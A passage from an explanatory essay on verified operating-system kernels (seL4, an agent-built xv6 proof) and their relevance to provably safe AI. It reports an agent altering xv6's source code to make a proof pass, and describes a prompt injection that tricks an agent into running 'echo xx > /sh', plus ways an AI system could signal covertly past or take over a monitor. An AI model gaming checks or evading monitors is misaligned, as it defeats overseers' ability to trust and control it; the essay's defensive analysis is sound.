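| File system, pipes and disk driver | Outside the kernel and its proof | Proved, including recovery from power failure |
| Every system call finishes | Proved | Not proved |
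| Protection against unauthorised changes | Proved for any policy that meets certain conditions | Proved for kernel memory, and for files when a program runs in the sandbox |
| Confidentiality between programs | Proved, except for timing leaks | Not proved |

The xv6 proof covers more of the machine and more of what people expect from an operating system, but the seL4 proof better meets the needs of users who run an untrusted program alongside one that holds secrets. Those users would gain little from a verified file system if the kernel could leak the contents of its files.

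seL4 also comes with limits on how long the kernel can take. On an older Arm board, an analysis of the binary showed that no system call could hold up the processor for more than 436 microseconds at a stretch. The longest that Klein and colleagues managed to produce in tests was 81. No such analysis exists for xv6.

Code size is a poor guide to how much a kernel does. xv6 has fewer lines than seL4, even though it includes a file system and a disk driver and seL4 does not. But xv6 is a teaching system with simple data structures, and it may stop the whole machine when it runs out of certain resources, which a kernel in a car must not do.

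seL4 is in commercial use. Heiser lists electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO, starting with a model launched in 2024, as well as an aircraft communication system and national security systems. Boeing flew an unmanned helicopter with seL4 in its mission computer as part of a US military research programme. The programme's attack team was given complete control of a Linux virtual machine running on seL4, and could not break out of it. The same team had successfully attacked the vehicles' original systems. As Klein and colleagues acknowledge, this does not prove security, but it is evidence that the proof's assumptions are realistic. A deployed copy of seL4 benefits from the proofs only if it uses a verified configuration.

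### Does effort grow with the square of the specification?

*Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found that proof length grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved. The data were 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large developments in Isabelle. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) had found that labour grows in proportion to lines of proof. Together, the two results imply that a statement twice as large takes about four times as much work to prove.

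The quadratic relationship was measured for single lemmas, but Heiser applies it to whole kernels. He reasons that every operation might break every invariant, so a kernel with 10 operations and 10 invariants has 100 combinations to check, and one with 20 of each has 400.

The few available figures give the rule mixed support. By Heiser's count, seL4 has 4,900 lines of specification and 165,000 of proof. Scaled from seL4, the rule predicts about 20,000 lines of proof for SeKVM, which has 1,700 lines of specification. The actual figure is 24,000. For CertiKOS, which has 1,400 lines of specification, the rule predicts about 13,500 lines of proof, but the actual figure is 95,000. Heiser notes that CertiKOS does not fit and warns against reading too much into so few systems.

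For xv6, it is unclear which line count to use. The statement of the console theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, not counting the model of the RISC-V core, while the specifications of the kernel's functions take up 85,030 lines. Using the larger count would multiply the predicted effort by more than 300.

### How modules reduce the effort

If effort does grow with the square, dividing a system into modules saves a lot of it. For a specification of size *n* and *k* equal modules:

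```
one piece:      n²
k modules:      k × (n/k)²  =  n²/k
```

Splitting the code into ten modules would, in theory, cut the proof effort to a tenth. In practice the saving is smaller, because each module needs its own specification and someone must prove that the modules work together correctly. Heiser doubts that splitting would help with seL4 at all, because nearly everything in it depends on everything else. Its designers had already moved the easily separated parts out of the kernel.

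Those parts are a better target for verification. Heiser's group has built LionsOS, an operating system that runs on seL4 as a set of isolated programs, most of them under 500 lines. One of its Ethernet drivers has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same hardware. seL4 prevents the programs from interfering with one another except through defined channels, so researchers can verify each one separately. Heiser reports that early attempts with automated tools suggest this is feasible.

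Heiser's 2025 article now looks too pessimistic about the cost of verification. He did not expect anyone to verify a kernel really like seL4 "at significantly less cost anytime soon", but about eighteen months later two researchers and their agents had verified xv6 in 102 days. xv6 is arguably not really like seL4, since it has no capabilities and no proof of confidentiality. But its proof covers concurrency and hardware that the seL4 proof avoids, and took less than a tenth of the human labour.

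### A kernel a thousand times larger

Suppose a kernel had 8.5 million lines of code, a thousand times as many as seL4, and a specification that was also a thousand times as long. Scaling up from seL4's 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof gives:

| Assumption | Labour | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Effort grows with the square of the size | 11 million person-years | 200 billion |
| The kernel splits into a thousand independent modules | 11,000 person-years | 200 million |

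The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, and a real kernel would fall between them, because many of Linux's drivers are largely independent of one another while its memory management affects almost everything. The calculation also extrapolates a pattern found in single lemmas far beyond the sizes anyone has measured, and it assumes that people write the proofs by hand at the 2009 rate. It shows that a large kernel's structure would affect the labour more than its length would, but it cannot give a useful estimate of that labour.

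### Could anyone verify Linux by the end of 2027?

That leaves about thirteen months. The Linux source tree has 31.4 million lines of code, about 4,700 times as many as xv6. At 109 lines of proof per line of code, a proof would need 3.4 billion lines. At the xv6 project's rate of about 15,700 lines a day, one such project would take 600 years, and finishing in time would require about 560 of them working in parallel.

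The volume of proof, 3.4 billion lines, is not the main obstacle. Claude's proofs about 123 libraries already come to 180 million lines, about a nineteenth of that total. Checking would also be manageable, since a 24-core machine checks the whole xv6 development in 81 minutes and would need about four months for 3.4 billion lines, and many machines could share the work.

Finding people to direct the work is harder. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to design most of the abstractions and invariants themselves, and few people could do this for Linux. The estimate also assumes that effort grows only in proportion to size. If it grew with the square of the size, the proof would be 4,700 times as long as estimated. Somebody would also first have to write a formal specification of what Linux should do, while its developers kept changing the kernel.

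Verifying a single configuration for a single machine is more realistic. If that configuration came to a million lines, the same arithmetic would give 109 million lines of proof, or about 18 projects like xv6 running for thirteen months. Proving only that the kernel never crashes or accesses memory incorrectly would take less work. Agents are also improving quickly, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that the port to Lean needed far less supervision than the original proof. Someone could therefore conceivably prove such a property for a stripped-down Linux by the end of 2027. A proof of full functional correctness for the whole source tree is very unlikely by then, unless agents learn to design the specifications and invariants themselves.

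## What a verified kernel still takes on trust

A kernel with a correct proof can still fail if one of the proof's assumptions is false, or if its users need a property that nobody proved. The cache-maintenance bug in seL4, for example, was in code that the proof assumes to be correct.

### What has to be right in seL4 and xv6

| Does the theorem depend on it? | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | No on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, yes elsewhere | No |
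| Assembly and start-up code | Yes | No |
| The kernel's handling of the TLB and caches | Yes | No |
| Devices that use DMA | Yes, unless hardware confines them | Yes, the disk must behave like its model |
| Definition of the instruction set | Yes, for the binary proof | Yes |
| Models of shared memory and power failure | No, the proof leaves these out | Yes |
| Proof tools | Isabelle/HOL, plus HOL4 and SMT solvers for the binary | Rocq, and the tool that translates the RISC-V definition |

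The seL4 Foundation relies on manual review for the unproved code. It attributes these gaps to limited resources. Its team proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct down to an executable specification.

The assumption about the TLB matters whenever the kernel takes memory away from a program. Suppose the kernel removes a page from program A's page table and gives it to program B. If a core still has A's old entry for that page in its TLB, A can keep reading and writing the page until the kernel clears the entry. seL4's proof has no model of the TLB, so it cannot show that the kernel clears the entry in time.

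A device that uses DMA bypasses the processor's page tables. A program that controls a network card could make the card write a packet over the kernel's code. The builder of an seL4 system must therefore either trust the driver or use an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory a device can reach. According to Heiser, LionsOS uses an IOMMU when it reuses Linux drivers.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided these assumptions by modelling more of the machine, so their theorem depends on more models. It also depends on a Python script that copies the binary's bytes into Rocq. If the script changed a byte, the theorem would be about a different kernel from the one on the machine.

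### A false theorem in Lean

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that was short enough to fit in a screenshot. Its article *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the proof used a function that extracts part of a string. Given a request for one byte at an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition of the function returned an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string.

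Lean has a command, `native_decide`, that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as a proof. Trail of Bits evaluated the same expression with and without `native_decide`, and used the results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement, including Fermat's theorem, follows from that contradiction.

The part of Lean that checks proofs was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Lean's list of the axioms behind the false proof also showed an extra one for the compiled code. The equivalent list for xv6 has three axioms. One is the standard principle that two functions are equal if they give equal results for every input, and the RISC-V model needs the other two for certain memory instructions. Producing this list takes Rocq 17 of the 81 minutes it needs to check the whole development.

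### A mistake in the official RISC-V model

Each entry in a RISC-V page table has one bit that records whether a program has used the page and another that records whether it has changed the page. On some processors the hardware sets these bits itself. In the official Sail definition, the core did this by writing the entry back without checking that it was still valid:

| Step | What happens | Entry for page 5 |
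|---|---|---|
| 1 | Core 1 looks up page 5 for program A | Valid |
| 2 | The kernel, running on core 2, clears the entry to free the page | Empty |
| 3 | Core 1 writes back its copy with the "changed" bit set | Valid again |

Program A could then write to a page that the kernel had given to another program. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the mistake when they could not prove their invariant about page tables and the TLB. The model's developers agreed it was a bug. In the corrected version, the core checks and updates the entry in one indivisible step. Agents took 10.9 hours to move the xv6 proof to that version, which also included other changes.

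This mistake let the modelled processor do something harmful that a correct one would not, so it blocked a proof that should have succeeded. The opposite mistake, leaving out something that real processors do, is more dangerous because the proof can succeed although the kernel fails on a real machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's first model, for example, left out the instruction cache.

Translating the model into a proof assistant can introduce further errors, such as the faulty "and" and "or" in the Lean version. Kaashoek and Zeldovich repaired the translation tool, so anyone else who uses it to produce a Lean model will benefit.

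### Testing the model against other machines

Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 tests to look for behaviour missing from their model, and ran them on the emulator QEMU, a RISC-V board and a simulation of the CVA6 processor design. Each test consists of a few assembly instructions that leave their results in a four-kilobyte page of memory. For every page of results a machine produced, they had to prove in Rocq that the model could produce the same page. When several cores raced to access memory, one test could give different results, and each proof had to set out an order of events that led to one of them.

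The tests uncovered 35 discrepancies. Some were harmless, such as QEMU reporting a feature that the model did not support. Others required changes to the model and the proofs:

| In the model | On a test machine | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| The disk handled requests in order | QEMU's disk sometimes reordered them | Changed the model and repaired the disk driver's proof |
| Every core saw each write immediately | Cores in QEMU sometimes read old values | Replaced the memory model |
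| Cores always fetched current instructions | The board ran old instructions until it reached a fence | Added an instruction cache |
| Each TLB lookup had only one of 64 slots it could occupy | QEMU kept a lookup that the model had replaced | Left the model unchanged |

The last discrepancy could in principle hide a bug, since a kernel that fails to clear an old TLB entry might be safe in the model only because another lookup always replaces that entry. Kaashoek and Zeldovich would prefer a model that allows TLBs of any size and arrangement, but considered that change beyond their project.

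Tests cover only a sample of a machine's behaviour. The disk and serial-port tests ran only on QEMU because the other two machines have different devices. The board also lacks some control registers that xv6 uses and does not set the page-table bits in hardware, so the xv6 theorem does not apply to it.

### Chips that depart from their specification

An instruction set's definition describes what a chip should do, but chips can have bugs, as the Serval team found. Heiser acknowledges that nothing guarantees that the Arm and RISC-V chips running seL4 follow their formal definitions. A proof down to the circuits would rule out such design mistakes, but proofs like this exist only for small processors.

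They would not rule out Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same rows of memory cells often enough in a short time to disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. In 2015, researchers at Google used this effect to alter page tables and take control of a Linux machine from an ordinary program.

A kernel's proof assumes that memory keeps its value until something writes to it. The Rowhammer attack breaks that assumption, so it could work on a verified kernel too. Error-correcting memory and more frequent refreshing make the attack harder. Heiser says "all bets are off" for seL4, as for any other operating system, in cases of Rowhammer, radiation or overclocking.

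### Leaks through timing

Instruction set definitions don't specify how long instructions take, so seL4's confidentiality proof covers information that one program could read from the kernel's data, but not what it could learn by timing operations.

Suppose two programs take turns on one core and share its cache. The first fills the cache with its own data, waits for the second to run, and then times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means that the second program's memory accesses displaced that data from the cache. If the second program uses bits of a secret key to look up entries in a table, the first can work out some of those bits from which reads were slow.

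Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, can expose data that a program is never supposed to read at all. Imagine a kernel containing this code, where a user program supplies `i`:

```c
if (i < length)
  y = table[64 * data[i]];
```

To save time, the processor may predict that `i` is within bounds and start on the second line before it has finished the check. If the prediction was wrong, it discards `y`, but the part of `table` that it fetched stays in the cache. An attacker can choose an `i` far beyond the end of `data`, find out which part of `table` is in the cache, and so work out the secret byte stored at `data[i]`. Under the rules of the instruction set the second line never ran, so the code is functionally correct even though it leaks the byte.

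Heiser's group is developing a remedy, called time protection, for seL4. The kernel gives each domain its own portion of any shared cache by choosing memory pages that map to different portions. Before switching domains on a core, it clears the core's private caches and the records the core uses to make predictions. It also makes every switch take the same time, so that the time spent clearing reveals nothing. This works only if the processor gives the kernel a way to clear everything that affects timing. In March 2026, Heiser described the work as still in progress.

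### Incomplete and incorrect specifications

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program for compressing and unpacking files, and proved much of it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems guarantees that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post by kirancodes, describes having Claude attack the program. The blogger first removed the proofs and documentation, because Claude might give up if it knew the code was verified.

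In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere:

- A ZIP file states the size of its compressed contents. The part of lean-zip that reads this number, which has no proofs, requested that much memory without comparing the number with the file's real size. A file of 156 bytes could therefore crash the program.
- Lean's runtime, which allocates memory for every Lean program, added 24 bytes to the requested size without checking for overflow. For the largest 64-bit number the total wrapped around to 23, so the runtime could then read far more data into the buffer than it could hold.

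The compression theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, whereas an attacker would send a malformed file. The lack of memory errors on such files is probably due more to Lean's safety rules than to this theorem.

Tobias Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* reports similar limits for security software that agents wrote in Ada/SPARK. The verification tool proved 49,280 conditions but missed some defects. It proved that selected cryptographic functions compute the right result, but for the rest it showed only that the code has no run-time errors, a check that an encryption routine with the wrong constant could pass. Philipp's remedies were to compare outputs with published answers, connect the software to other implementations, and have people review the specifications.

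The specification may contain a wrong constant. Symbolic Software (2026) reports that the verified library libcrux had such a mistake in its formal specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers. The company was in a dispute with the library's makers at the time, but anyone can check the constant against the published standard.

### Is specification now the bottleneck?

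Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells such expertise, but they give good examples. In one, researchers asked an AI system to formalise a deliberately false step, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The system wrote a theorem in which *x* had to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is never true and the false conclusion follows. The first crash-safety theorem for xv6 was vacuous in a similar way.

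Another agent's Lean statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original mathematics only 60.5% of the time. Models of existing programs can go wrong in the same way. When researchers asked Claude to model how the database Etcd keeps its servers in agreement, it essentially reproduced a textbook model of the general method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The xv6 proof avoids this problem because it is about the kernel's own bytes, although people still had to model the hardware.

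*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that others can reproduce a reported bug, but a claim that a program has been proved correct requires them to trust more than the proof. They don't have to check the proof itself, but they do have to check the definitions, the model and the proof tool, and a mistake in any of them may invalidate the claim. Readers used to trust projects such as seL4 partly because the researchers had put years of work and their reputations into them, and other experts had reviewed the results. AI-written proofs now appear far too quickly to earn trust this way. Keles therefore proposes naming the properties that someone has proved instead of calling software "formally verified". This would make it harder to confuse a proof that a program never crashes with a proof that it keeps secrets.

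### Auditing the theorem

To measure how much a reader would have to check, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used a Rocq command to list every definition that the meaning of their console theorem depends on. There are 630 of them, in 4,627 lines:

| What the definitions describe | Lines |
|---|---|
| The serial ports, interrupt controller and disk | 1,797 |
| What the theorem concludes, including the legal console output | 1,591 |
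| The rest of the machine, including shared memory | 1,202 |
| The initial disk image | 37 |

The official definition of the RISC-V core adds 21,212 lines. Together they make up about 1.6% of the Rocq development. The definitions contain no separation logic, so a reader does not need to understand the method of proof. A narrower theorem, which guarantees only that the file system stays consistent, depends on 4,035 lines.

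A specialist could realistically audit 4,627 lines, which largely answers the objection that nobody can tell what an AI-written proof establishes. But reading may not be enough to find mistakes in the longer RISC-V definition. RISC-V International adopted that definition with the page-table bug in it, and the bug was found only when someone tried to prove a theorem that depended on the faulty part. Auditing therefore works best alongside conformance tests and attempts to prove further theorems.

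### Attacks on a helicopter and a drone

Attacks on working systems are a useful test of a proof's assumptions, because attackers need not respect them. The best-documented attacks come from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that a Red Team of professional attackers assessed a small quadcopter and Boeing's unmanned helicopter at the start of the programme and after each of its three 18-month phases.

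*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Red Team had the design documents, source code and binaries. The team compromised the original helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory faults in other companies' components. The researchers put seL4 on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground. They also rewrote critical programs in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors, and generated much of the code that connects the components from a model they had analysed.

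The Red Team attacked the new system for six weeks without success, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. It also failed when DARPA let it start from inside the partition that ran the camera, even during a flight with two test pilots on board. Cofer and colleagues describe two failed attacks from the flight tests. One used an infected USB device, and the other used tampered camera software to try to change the helicopter's route.

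The Red Team's final report called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and reported no memory corruption or breaches of isolation in the verified components. The tests do not support the stronger claim in DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) that proving what software does and does not do "implies someone cannot hack it". They left out radio jamming and attackers who had stolen an authorised user's identity. The helicopter's flight computer also ran VxWorks, an unverified commercial system, and relied on the mission computer to shield it from the outside world.

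The tests also cannot show how much the kernel's proof contributed, because the researchers changed the kernel, the programming language and the system's structure together. An unverified microkernel might have contained the same attacks. However, skilled people had six weeks and full documentation, and they found no false assumption they could exploit.

On 6 August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention, and invited attendees to attack it. A week later, Gernot Heiser announced that seL4 had withstood their attacks. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a video in which attackers enter an ordinary quadcopter through its camera software, replace its encryption keys and fly it to their own base. Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Showcases Hacker Proof Software at 2021 DEF CON* reports that attackers also got into the protected version's camera software but could not reach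 the flight controls.

The DEF CON result is weaker evidence than the helicopter tests. The convention lasts only a few days, and someone who knows an unpublished way to exploit a processor has little reason to reveal it at a public challenge.

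## What verified kernels offer to provably safe AI

Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to come with machine-checked proofs, as seL4 does. They hope to guarantee that a system will not cause serious harm, because tests can always miss something. Two papers set out this agenda in 2023 and 2024. Both relied on AI learning to write long proofs about software, which it had done by 2026.

### Two proposals

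*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. A program comes with a proof that it meets certain requirements, and the machine checks the proof before running the program. It doesn't matter who wrote the program, since even a hostile superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this rule to physical devices. A DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety, and the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large AI models would accept only certified programs.

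Their plan includes a global standard for operating systems that consist of proof-carrying code and run no other code. They cite seL4 as a kernel that people managed to build and verify, but only with "gargantuan effort". They want AI to do the same work quickly enough to cover all important infrastructure.

In their plan, a neural network learns a task, and AI then turns what the network has learned into ordinary code with a proof, since they do not expect anyone to verify a large network directly. Part of the plan would depend on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers.

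Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof is enough. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of its safety exists, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a capable enough attacker may find it. This argument is correct for a precise model of a finite machine, and only for properties that somebody can state precisely. Even then, the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one does not show that an attack exists.

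*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, describes a broader family of approaches in which the guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. Each approach has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

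The xv6 proof has counterparts to all three:

| Part | In the xv6 proof | For a general AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Cores, memory, disk, serial ports and power supply | Everything the assistant's answers can affect, including people |
| Safety specification | Legal output on the console | No harm to anyone |
| Verifier | Rocq | A tool that can connect the assistant's outputs to harm |

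Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, and specifications from 0 to 7, by how much safety they would provide. A machine-checked proof like xv6's reaches level 9 on the verifier scale, where level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read. A hand-written specification of a limited property, such as xv6's, belongs at level 3 on the specification scale, where level 7 would cover everything people might want in every context.

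Verified kernels would fit into some of their examples. In one, an AI system works out what existing software is supposed to do and writes a replacement with a proof that it has no bugs. In another, an AI system manages a data centre whose customers share machines. The world model includes isolation between customers, which a verified kernel could justify.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Under Dalrymple, who launched it, the programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", which check its proposed actions.

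By late 2025, frontier models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for this work. He thought it would probably choose nobody, because general models would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled the competition.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple has since become a technical advisor and Nora Ammann now directs the programme. Ammann wrote there in May 2026 that ARIA had moved the £18 million intended for machine learning to open-source tools that let many AI agents write models and proofs in parallel. She also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It will end in late 2027.

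The first applications of provably safe AI are in cybersecurity. Ammann points to seL4's performance in DARPA's HACMS tests as evidence that verified software can withstand attack, and she lists kernels, processors and firmware among possible projects. In 2025 Dalrymple favoured a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now send data over the internet that once travelled on dedicated wires.

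The editor of a newsletter about this research made a similar change in late 2025, renaming it from *Progress in GSAI* ("guaranteed safe AI") to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* One reason was that "guarantee" does not suggest "swiss cheese", safety engineers' image of several layers of protection that each have holes. A verified kernel can be one strong layer, so it fits this more modest aim better than the original aim of guaranteed safety.

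### Which theorem each use needs

A verified kernel could isolate an AI system's processes from the rest of a machine, protect the software that monitors or limits the system, or serve as evidence that proofs can scale.

| Use | What someone has to prove | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the AI system | It cannot change other programs' data | Yes | Yes for memory, and for files when it runs in the sandbox |
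| | It cannot learn other programs' secrets | Yes, except through timing | No |
| Protect a monitor | The AI system cannot change the monitor or get round it | Yes, if the policy leaves no other route | Only that it cannot change the monitor's memory |
| | The monitor gets to run in time | Partly | No |
| Show that proofs scale | A strong theorem about a realistic system, at a known cost | 11 person-years, plus 9 on tools | 102 days |

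The entries for seL4 apply only to configurations that have the relevant proofs, all of which run on one core.

Operators can also isolate an AI system in a virtual machine, in which case the hypervisor has to be correct. SeKVM has a proof that protects virtual machines' data. BlueRock, a company that verified a small hypervisor called NOVA, has released its specifications and proofs as free software, according to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*

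### An agent runs an unknown program

AI agents often download or write programs and run them straight away. Suppose an agent runs on one computer and types commands at the console of another, which runs xv6. The xv6 machine's disk contains the agent's file `notes` and a program called `tool` that nobody has checked. The agent types `seccomp tool`, which starts `tool` in xv6's sandbox.

| What `tool` might do | Does the xv6 proof rule it out? |
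|---|---|
| Write to kernel memory | Yes |
| Enter the kernel other than through its trap handler | Yes |
| Write to another program's memory | Yes |
| Change `notes` | Yes, unless `tool` started with that file already open |
| Make the machine misbehave after a restart | Yes |
| Learn another program's secrets | No |
| Print false results or a fake prompt | No |
| Use up the memory or the processor's time | No |
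| Run forever | No |

The guarantees hold whatever bytes `tool` contains, because the user-mode theorem covers every program. As part of that theorem, Kaashoek and Zeldovich prove that the processor's control registers are set so that every interrupt and every error in the program goes to the kernel's handler.

The sandbox stops `tool` from opening `notes`, but another program could still pass it secrets through memory use. All programs on xv6 share one pool of memory, so a program that knows a password could send it to `tool` one bit at a time, by filling the memory for a 1 and freeing it for a 0. `tool` would read each bit by checking whether its own request for memory succeeded. This would not violate xv6's theorem, because the allocator's specification permits a request to fail at any time.

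seL4 closes this route because each program supplies the memory that the kernel uses on its behalf. Its confidentiality theorem also covers every other route through the kernel's data, though not timing. But seL4 has no file system or shell of its own, so someone building the same sandbox on it would have to add them as ordinary programs and trust or verify those too.

False output is especially dangerous when the user is an AI agent. `tool` could print a message telling the agent to repair the machine by typing `echo xx > /sh`. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data an AI model reads. If the agent runs this command after returning to the real shell, it overwrites the shell's program file, and from then on the theorem permits any output, even after a restart. The sandbox would still have worked as Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved, because the agent itself overwrote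 the file.

An operator could prevent this by giving the agent fewer rights, for example by making the shell's file impossible to overwrite from the console. The changed system would need a new theorem, but much of the existing proof would still apply, because the kernel's specification does not depend on which programs run on it.

### Protecting the software that watches the AI

In the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, an AI system can act on the world only after a verifier approves its output. They also suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong. If any appear, a backup takes over, because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. The verifier, the monitor and the backup are programs, and the AI system must not be able to alter or bypass them.

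On seL4, a designer could put the AI system, the monitor and the network driver in separate parts of the machine and allow only these flows:

```
AI system  →  monitor  →  network driver
```

Integrity then means that the AI system cannot change the monitor's private memory or send anything directly to the network driver. Confidentiality means that, except through timing, the driver can learn about the AI system's data only from what the monitor passes on. The design needs both. Without confidentiality, for example, the AI system might signal to a compromised driver through shared kernel state, and the driver could send the message outside.

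The kernel's proof does not show that the monitor is correct, so the monitor must be verified as well. If a long message overflows a buffer in the monitor, the AI system could take over the monitor and use all of the monitor's rights, and seL4 would allow every action those rights permit.

The xv6 project shows how one might verify programs that run on a verified kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe everything a program can observe, including its registers, memory, open files and process number, and give rules for how each instruction and system call changes it. They used these rules to prove the shell and `echo` correct without revisiting the kernel's proof. A developer could verify a small monitor in the same way, though the hard part would be specifying which outputs it should approve.

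A monitor also has to run often enough. The theorem about xv6 would still hold if the monitor never ran again. seL4 can give the monitor a fixed time slot, but guaranteeing that it reacts within a deadline also requires an upper bound on how long kernel calls take, which exists only for certain processors.

The xv6 project had to limit what its agents could do. When an agent changed xv6's source code to make a proof pass, Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed because the agent had no permission to update the official copy. A verified kernel makes ordinary access restrictions like this one harder to evade, but somebody still has to choose the right restrictions.

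### Why the proof does not cover a neural network's decisions

A verified kernel's theorem holds for every program that runs on the kernel, which makes it useful against attackers. For the same reason, the theorem contains no information about what a particular AI model will do. It would still hold if an operator replaced a safe model with a dangerous one.

Isolation protects only against actions that the policy forbids. An agent that books travel needs email and a means of payment. If a fraudster persuades it to pay for a hotel that does not exist, the agent uses only permitted channels, and the kernel correctly delivers every message. Removing those channels would prevent the fraud, but the agent could then no longer book travel.

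Ruling out the bad payment would require a theorem about the agent's choices, and therefore a specification of harm. Harm is harder to specify than the state of a memory page, which is either free or taken, because whether advice harms someone depends on facts about that person and the world. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring only that a chatbot never give advice that it believes to be harmful. That would avoid modelling the world, but it would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. They also warn against replacing harm with something easier to measure, because a system that optimises the substitute may score well on it while still doing harm.

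They suggest modelling people by specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Kernel proofs already treat programs this way. seL4's proof lets a program do anything to the memory it can access, which works because the hardware confines the program however it behaves. People are not confined in the same way. If the model lets a person respond to a message with any action, no message can be proved harmless. If it allows only reasonable responses, someone has to define those, and real people may respond in ways the definition excludes.

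Even specifications that sound simple can be hard to write. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. But the specification has to define what counts as access, including indirect ways to learn what the computer contains. seL4's confidentiality theorem, for example, took years of extra work and still does not cover leaks through timing.

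Neither seL4's proof nor xv6's covers GPUs and similar accelerators, where large AI models do most of their computing. These devices have their own memory and firmware and can use DMA. On seL4, the GPU's driver can run as an ordinary program and an IOMMU can stop the GPU from accessing the kernel's memory, but the designer has to trust the IOMMU. If two customers share a GPU, keeping their data apart inside it depends on its hardware, firmware and driver, which are large and mostly unverified. A customer's prompts or a company's model weights could therefore leak there even if the kernel worked perfectly.

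### Dickson's objection and the 2026 results

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, compares the plan of Dalrymple and colleagues with the methods structural engineers use to model the forces on a bridge and estimate tolerances. He argues that the plan goes far beyond these methods because its supporters hope to derive very strong proofs and guarantees from a formal safety specification.

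Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges. They write that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. Both comparisons are fair, but no engineer can prove that a real bridge will never fall. The history of bridges supports using mathematical models for AI safety, but it doesn't show that such models can provide guarantees as strong as those for a verified kernel.

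Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a system takes *n* steps, and at each step the world model is wrong with probability at most ε. If the system provably meets its specification in the model, then it meets it in reality with probability at least

```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

Over a thousand steps, the bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million and 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The guarantee can therefore be no better than the estimate of ε, and no theorem provides that estimate for a world that includes people.

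They also reply that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, and that if such planning is possible, so are accurate world models. This seems too quick, because an attacker has to predict the results of only one plan, while someone proving safety has to account for every output the system might produce. Similarly, writing a kernel exploit requires understanding one flaw, while writing a proof requires understanding the whole kernel.

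Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing, for instance, assumes that later use will resemble the tests. A self-driving car may complete a million miles safely and then become less safe because other drivers start driving more aggressively around it.

The xv6 project is evidence for Dickson's concern. A computer is far easier to model than a city or an economy, and an official definition of the processor already existed, yet tests revealed many differences between the model and other machines. The researchers could correct most of the important ones because they could run the same instructions on a real board as often as they liked, whereas nobody can repeat an economic crisis or a pandemic to test a world model.

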